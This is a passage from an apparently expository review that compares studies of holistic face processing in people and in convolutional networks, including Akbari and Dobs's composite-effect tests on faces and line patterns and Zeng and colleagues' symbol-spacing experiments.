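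Results from other networks support the explanation based on orientation. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* cites two studies in which networks trained on upside-down faces recognised upside-down faces better than upright ones. A mechanism that could only process upright faces would not produce this reversal.

The amount of training may matter too. Yovel and colleagues argue that it didn't affect the size of the inversion effect, because they found the same pattern with 30 and 260 classes, and with 1,000 classes of faces and objects. But *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* reports that the number of people in training and the number of photographs of each person both contributed to the effect. The bird study shows that the effect remained larger for faces than for objects at each amount of training, but the effect itself could still have changed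 in size.

It is also unclear what information the bird network used. Yovel and colleagues looked at the photographs of individual birds and saw no clear first-order or second-order configuration, so they suggest that a large inversion effect can develop without configural processing. This is plausible, but inspecting photographs doesn't show what a network uses, and this one could have learned the spacing of markings on the feathers. Changing the markings and their positions separately would provide better evidence.

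Weng and Dahl used manipulations of this kind, though not with birds. Their object-trained networks hardly used arrangement, but the use of arrangement differed only moderately between human, monkey and cartoon faces. Making fine distinctions may therefore lead to a face-like strategy mainly when the items share a facial layout. A network trained on birds could have a large inversion effect and still use a different strategy from one trained on faces.

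### Line patterns

The composite effect is a more specific test of holistic processing than the inversion effect. In *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*, Akbari and Dobs (2025) tested it with faces and abstract line patterns. The patterns were unfamiliar, but their lines tend to look like parts of a single figure.

First, 29 people saw a face or pattern for 0.2 seconds, then visual noise for half a second, then another face or pattern for 0.2 seconds. They had to say whether the two top halves were the same and ignore the bottom halves. On congruent trials, the bottom halves matched when the top halves matched and differed when the top halves differed, so judging by the bottom halves would give the right answer. On incongruent trials the reverse was true, so judging by them would give the wrong answer.

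A person who could ignore the bottom halves would do equally well on both kinds of trial. Someone who processed the pictures holistically would do better on congruent trials, especially when the two halves were aligned. The researchers therefore calculated a composite effect index:

index = (congruent − incongruent, aligned) − (congruent − incongruent, misaligned)

Suppose that when the halves are aligned, a person's sensitivity score is 2.5 on congruent trials and 1.5 on incongruent trials, a difference of 1.0. If the difference is 0.2 when the halves are misaligned, the index is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. People's measured indexes were similar for faces and line patterns.

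Akbari and Dobs then tested three VGG16 networks. One had learned to identify 1,714 people, one had learned to recognise 423 kinds of object, and one was untrained. A feedforward network has no memory of an earlier picture and isn't affected by the timing, so the researchers used a simpler test. They compared each layer's outputs for the two pictures and calculated

index = similarity when misaligned − similarity when aligned

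If the bottom halves change how a layer represents the identical top halves, its outputs should be less similar for aligned pictures than for misaligned ones. For instance, if the similarity were 0.90 for misaligned pictures and 0.80 for aligned ones, the index would be 0.10.

| Network | Composite effect for faces | Composite effect for line patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to identify people | Yes | Yes |
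| Trained to recognise objects | No | Yes |
| Untrained | No | No |

The untrained network is an important control because it had the same design and was given the same pictures. If the composite effect came only from differences in the pixels or from how convolution works, this network should have shown it too.

In the face-trained network, the effect for faces peaked at a later stage than the effect for line patterns. Turning the pictures upside down disrupted the effect for faces but not for line patterns. Akbari and Dobs conclude that holistic processing has two distinct mechanisms, a specialised one for faces and a general one for line patterns.

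The composite effect for faces required training on faces, which fits this conclusion. The effects for faces and lines also peak in different layers, which suggests that at least some of the units differ. The effect for lines could simply come from units that respond to long, continuous lines. Lines can continue across the join when the two halves are aligned, but shifting one half breaks them, so these units would respond differently to aligned and misaligned patterns.

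The inversion result is weaker evidence. The face network was trained on upright faces, so upside-down faces were unfamiliar. None of the networks was trained on line patterns in either orientation, so inverting the patterns did not make them less familiar. A network trained to identify individual upright line patterns might develop an inversion effect for them too.

For the same reason, this experiment changes the category without really keeping the strategy constant. The face network had learned to tell people apart, but no network had learned to tell line patterns apart. The experiment shows that a composite effect can occur without such training, but it can't show whether fine discrimination of line patterns and of faces would rely on the same units.

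### Symbol patterns that require spacing

In the preprint *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained people and networks to tell non-face patterns apart by particular strategies. Each pattern was a pentagon containing five symbols. Two were identical dots that appeared in every pattern, so only the other three could be used to tell the patterns apart.

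In the spacing task, a star was always at the top, a triangle at the lower left and an omega at the lower right, so the patterns shared a first-order arrangement, as faces do. They differed in the distance between the star and the centre of the pentagon, and in the distance between the two lower symbols.

| | Lower symbols far apart | Lower symbols close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Star far from centre** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
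| **Star close to centre** | Group 2 | Group 1 |

Assigning a pattern to the right group requires combining the two distances. A pattern whose star is far from the centre, for example, could belong to either group.

The part task used different symbols, and their positions gave no clue to the group. A pattern belonged to Group 1 if it contained both a copyright sign and a plus-minus sign, and to Group 2 if it contained both a heart and a double wavy line. The third symbol was a distractor from the opposite group. People also had to recognise two things in this task, so the tasks were similarly complex.

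Zeng and colleagues included the 20 of 32 students who learned both tasks well enough. By the end of 300 training trials, these students' accuracy was 95.5% in the spacing task and 97.2% in the part task. The students then sorted patterns that were upside down, misaligned, incomplete or changed by a new symbol. The researchers treated these four changes as versions of the inversion, misalignment, part–whole and composite tests used with faces.

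All four changes significantly slowed people in the spacing task. In the part task, inversion, misalignment and incomplete patterns did not significantly slow them. But the difference between the two tasks was not significant for inversion, so the human experiment doesn't show that inversion specifically disrupts the use of spacing. The difference between tasks was clearer for the other three changes.

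In a further experiment, people sorted patterns by their first-order arrangement. Each pattern had the same three symbols in one of six possible arrangements, and each symbol appeared equally often in every position in both groups. All four changes again slowed people down. The effects therefore don't require second-order spacing. They also don't require long experience, because people had practised for only about 30 minutes.

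### The networks trained on symbols

Zeng and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks already trained to recognise ImageNet objects, then trained 20 on the spacing task and another 20 on the part task. Each task had 1,440 training pictures, made by adding random noise to the patterns that people had seen. After training, the networks were more than 95% accurate on their training pictures.

The researchers then measured how each change affected the networks' accuracy and their probability for the right answer. The table shows the direction of each effect, which was the same for both measures.

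| Change to the pattern | Networks trained on spacing | Networks trained on parts |
|---|---|---|
| Upside down | Worse | Worse, but by less |
| Misaligned | Worse | Worse, but by less |
| Incomplete | Worse | Better |
| New symbol added in place of an old one | Worse | Better |

As Zeng and colleagues write, the networks trained on spacing had the full set of holistic effects and the networks trained on parts did not. But the part-trained networks still had significant inversion and misalignment effects. The size of these two effects can differ between strategies, but their presence alone doesn't show that a network relies on spacing.

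Part-trained networks could have an inversion effect for the same reason as the face and bird networks, which is that they were all trained on upright pictures. A heart or a copyright sign looks different upside down, so a network can have trouble recognising inverted symbols even if it doesn't use the distances between them.

In the first-order version of the experiment, misalignment reduced accuracy in both the arrangement-trained and part-trained networks, with no significant difference between them. The researchers could not have told from this result which strategy a network had learned.

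The incomplete and changed patterns separate the strategies better, but they may not measure holistic processing. In the spacing task, the composite version replaced the lower-right symbol with a new one and moved it by a random amount, which disrupted one of the two distances needed for the answer. Any network that used the distances would probably do worse, even if it measured each one separately and combined them only at the end.

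The part-trained networks may have improved for an equally simple reason. Every pattern in the part task contained a distractor from the wrong group. If the incomplete and changed patterns sometimes left out the distractor, they would be easier to sort than the originals, and the reversed effects would reflect the removal of misleading information.

Because the training images were noisy copies of the original patterns, the networks could also have memorised whole patterns without learning a general rule about distance. New patterns with the same rule but slightly different distances or different symbols would help to rule this out. Jang and colleagues did replace the letters in their patterns, and their networks still used the arrangement.

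### Why the line and symbol results seem to disagree

Akbari and Dobs found evidence of separate mechanisms for faces and line patterns, which seems to favour the category account. Zeng and colleagues found face-like effects in patterns that had to be sorted by their arrangement, which seems to favour the strategy account. The experiments differ in ways that make both results possible.

| | Line patterns | Symbol patterns |
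|---|---|---|
| Had the networks practised on these patterns? | No | Yes |
| Did the researchers also test the networks on faces? | Yes | No |
| What changed in the composite test? | The half that didn't matter for the answer | A symbol that could matter for the answer |
| What did the researchers measure? | Similarity of outputs in each layer | Accuracy and probability of the right answer |

The composite tests differ especially between the two studies. In Akbari and Dobs's test, the matching top halves remained, and the effect came from an irrelevant half. Zeng and colleagues changed a symbol that a network trained on spacing needed. Misalignment makes the top halves of faces easier to compare because it weakens the interference between the two halves, but it makes the symbol patterns harder to sort because it changes the distances within them.

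Zeng and colleagues' result supports the claim that learning to use arrangement is enough to make a network sensitive to changes in arrangement, whatever the category. Akbari and Dobs's result concerns where in a network that sensitivity arises. The two results are compatible, because a network could learn to use arrangement for both faces and symbols but do so in different units.

A combined experiment could train a network to identify people and to sort symbols by spacing, then apply Akbari and Dobs's layer-by-layer measure to both categories. If the effects peaked in the same layer, researchers would still need to lesion the face-selective units, because one layer can contain separate groups of units for faces and symbols.

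### Shared effects and shared units

Suppose two networks each identify both people and birds with 90% accuracy when the pictures are upright and 65% when they are upside down. Tests of the inversion effect cannot distinguish these networks, but silencing their face-selective units can. If silencing lowers accuracy for upright birds to 45% in the first network and only to 88% in the second, then the first uses many of the same units for people and birds, while the second uses largely different ones.

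This is possible because the inversion effect depends only on a network's answers to upright and upside-down pictures, and many different arrangements of units can give the same answers. Healthy people's scores would likewise hide a separation that brain damage can reveal, which is why patients such as RM, who could recognise cars but hardly any faces, are so informative.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A network could use the same units for people and birds but be trained on upright people and on birds in every orientation. It would then show an inversion effect for people but not for birds, and a researcher who looked only at these effects might conclude that it had two mechanisms.

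fMRI can locate the brain's response to objects of expertise, but it can't resolve individual neurons. Yovel and colleagues point to a region that responds to Pokémon characters in people who played the game extensively as children, and to the visual word form area, which responds to written words. They predict that experts who recognise individual birds will also develop a dedicated region. *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account* disagrees, citing evidence it calls strong and replicable that experience with non-face objects affects responses in the FFA itself.

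Zeng and colleagues provide some behavioural evidence for a shared mechanism in people. They tested 65 people on the symbol tasks and on the Cambridge Face Memory Test, a standard test of face recognition. People whose responses slowed more when the researchers altered the spacing patterns tended to be better at recognising faces, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.37 across the four kinds of change. The correlations were close to zero when people had sorted patterns by first-order arrangement, and none for the part tasks remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

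This correlation links the size of the effects to an ability measured only with faces, so it goes beyond showing that faces and symbols produce similar effects. General attentiveness does not easily explain it, because attentiveness should have affected the part task as well. But the correlation is modest. At 0.37, it means that the two measures share about 14% of their variance. The researchers also had to exclude 67 of the original 132 people for inattention. And the scores could still be correlated if people had separate neurons for the spacing of faces and the spacing of symbols, and both worked better in the same individuals.
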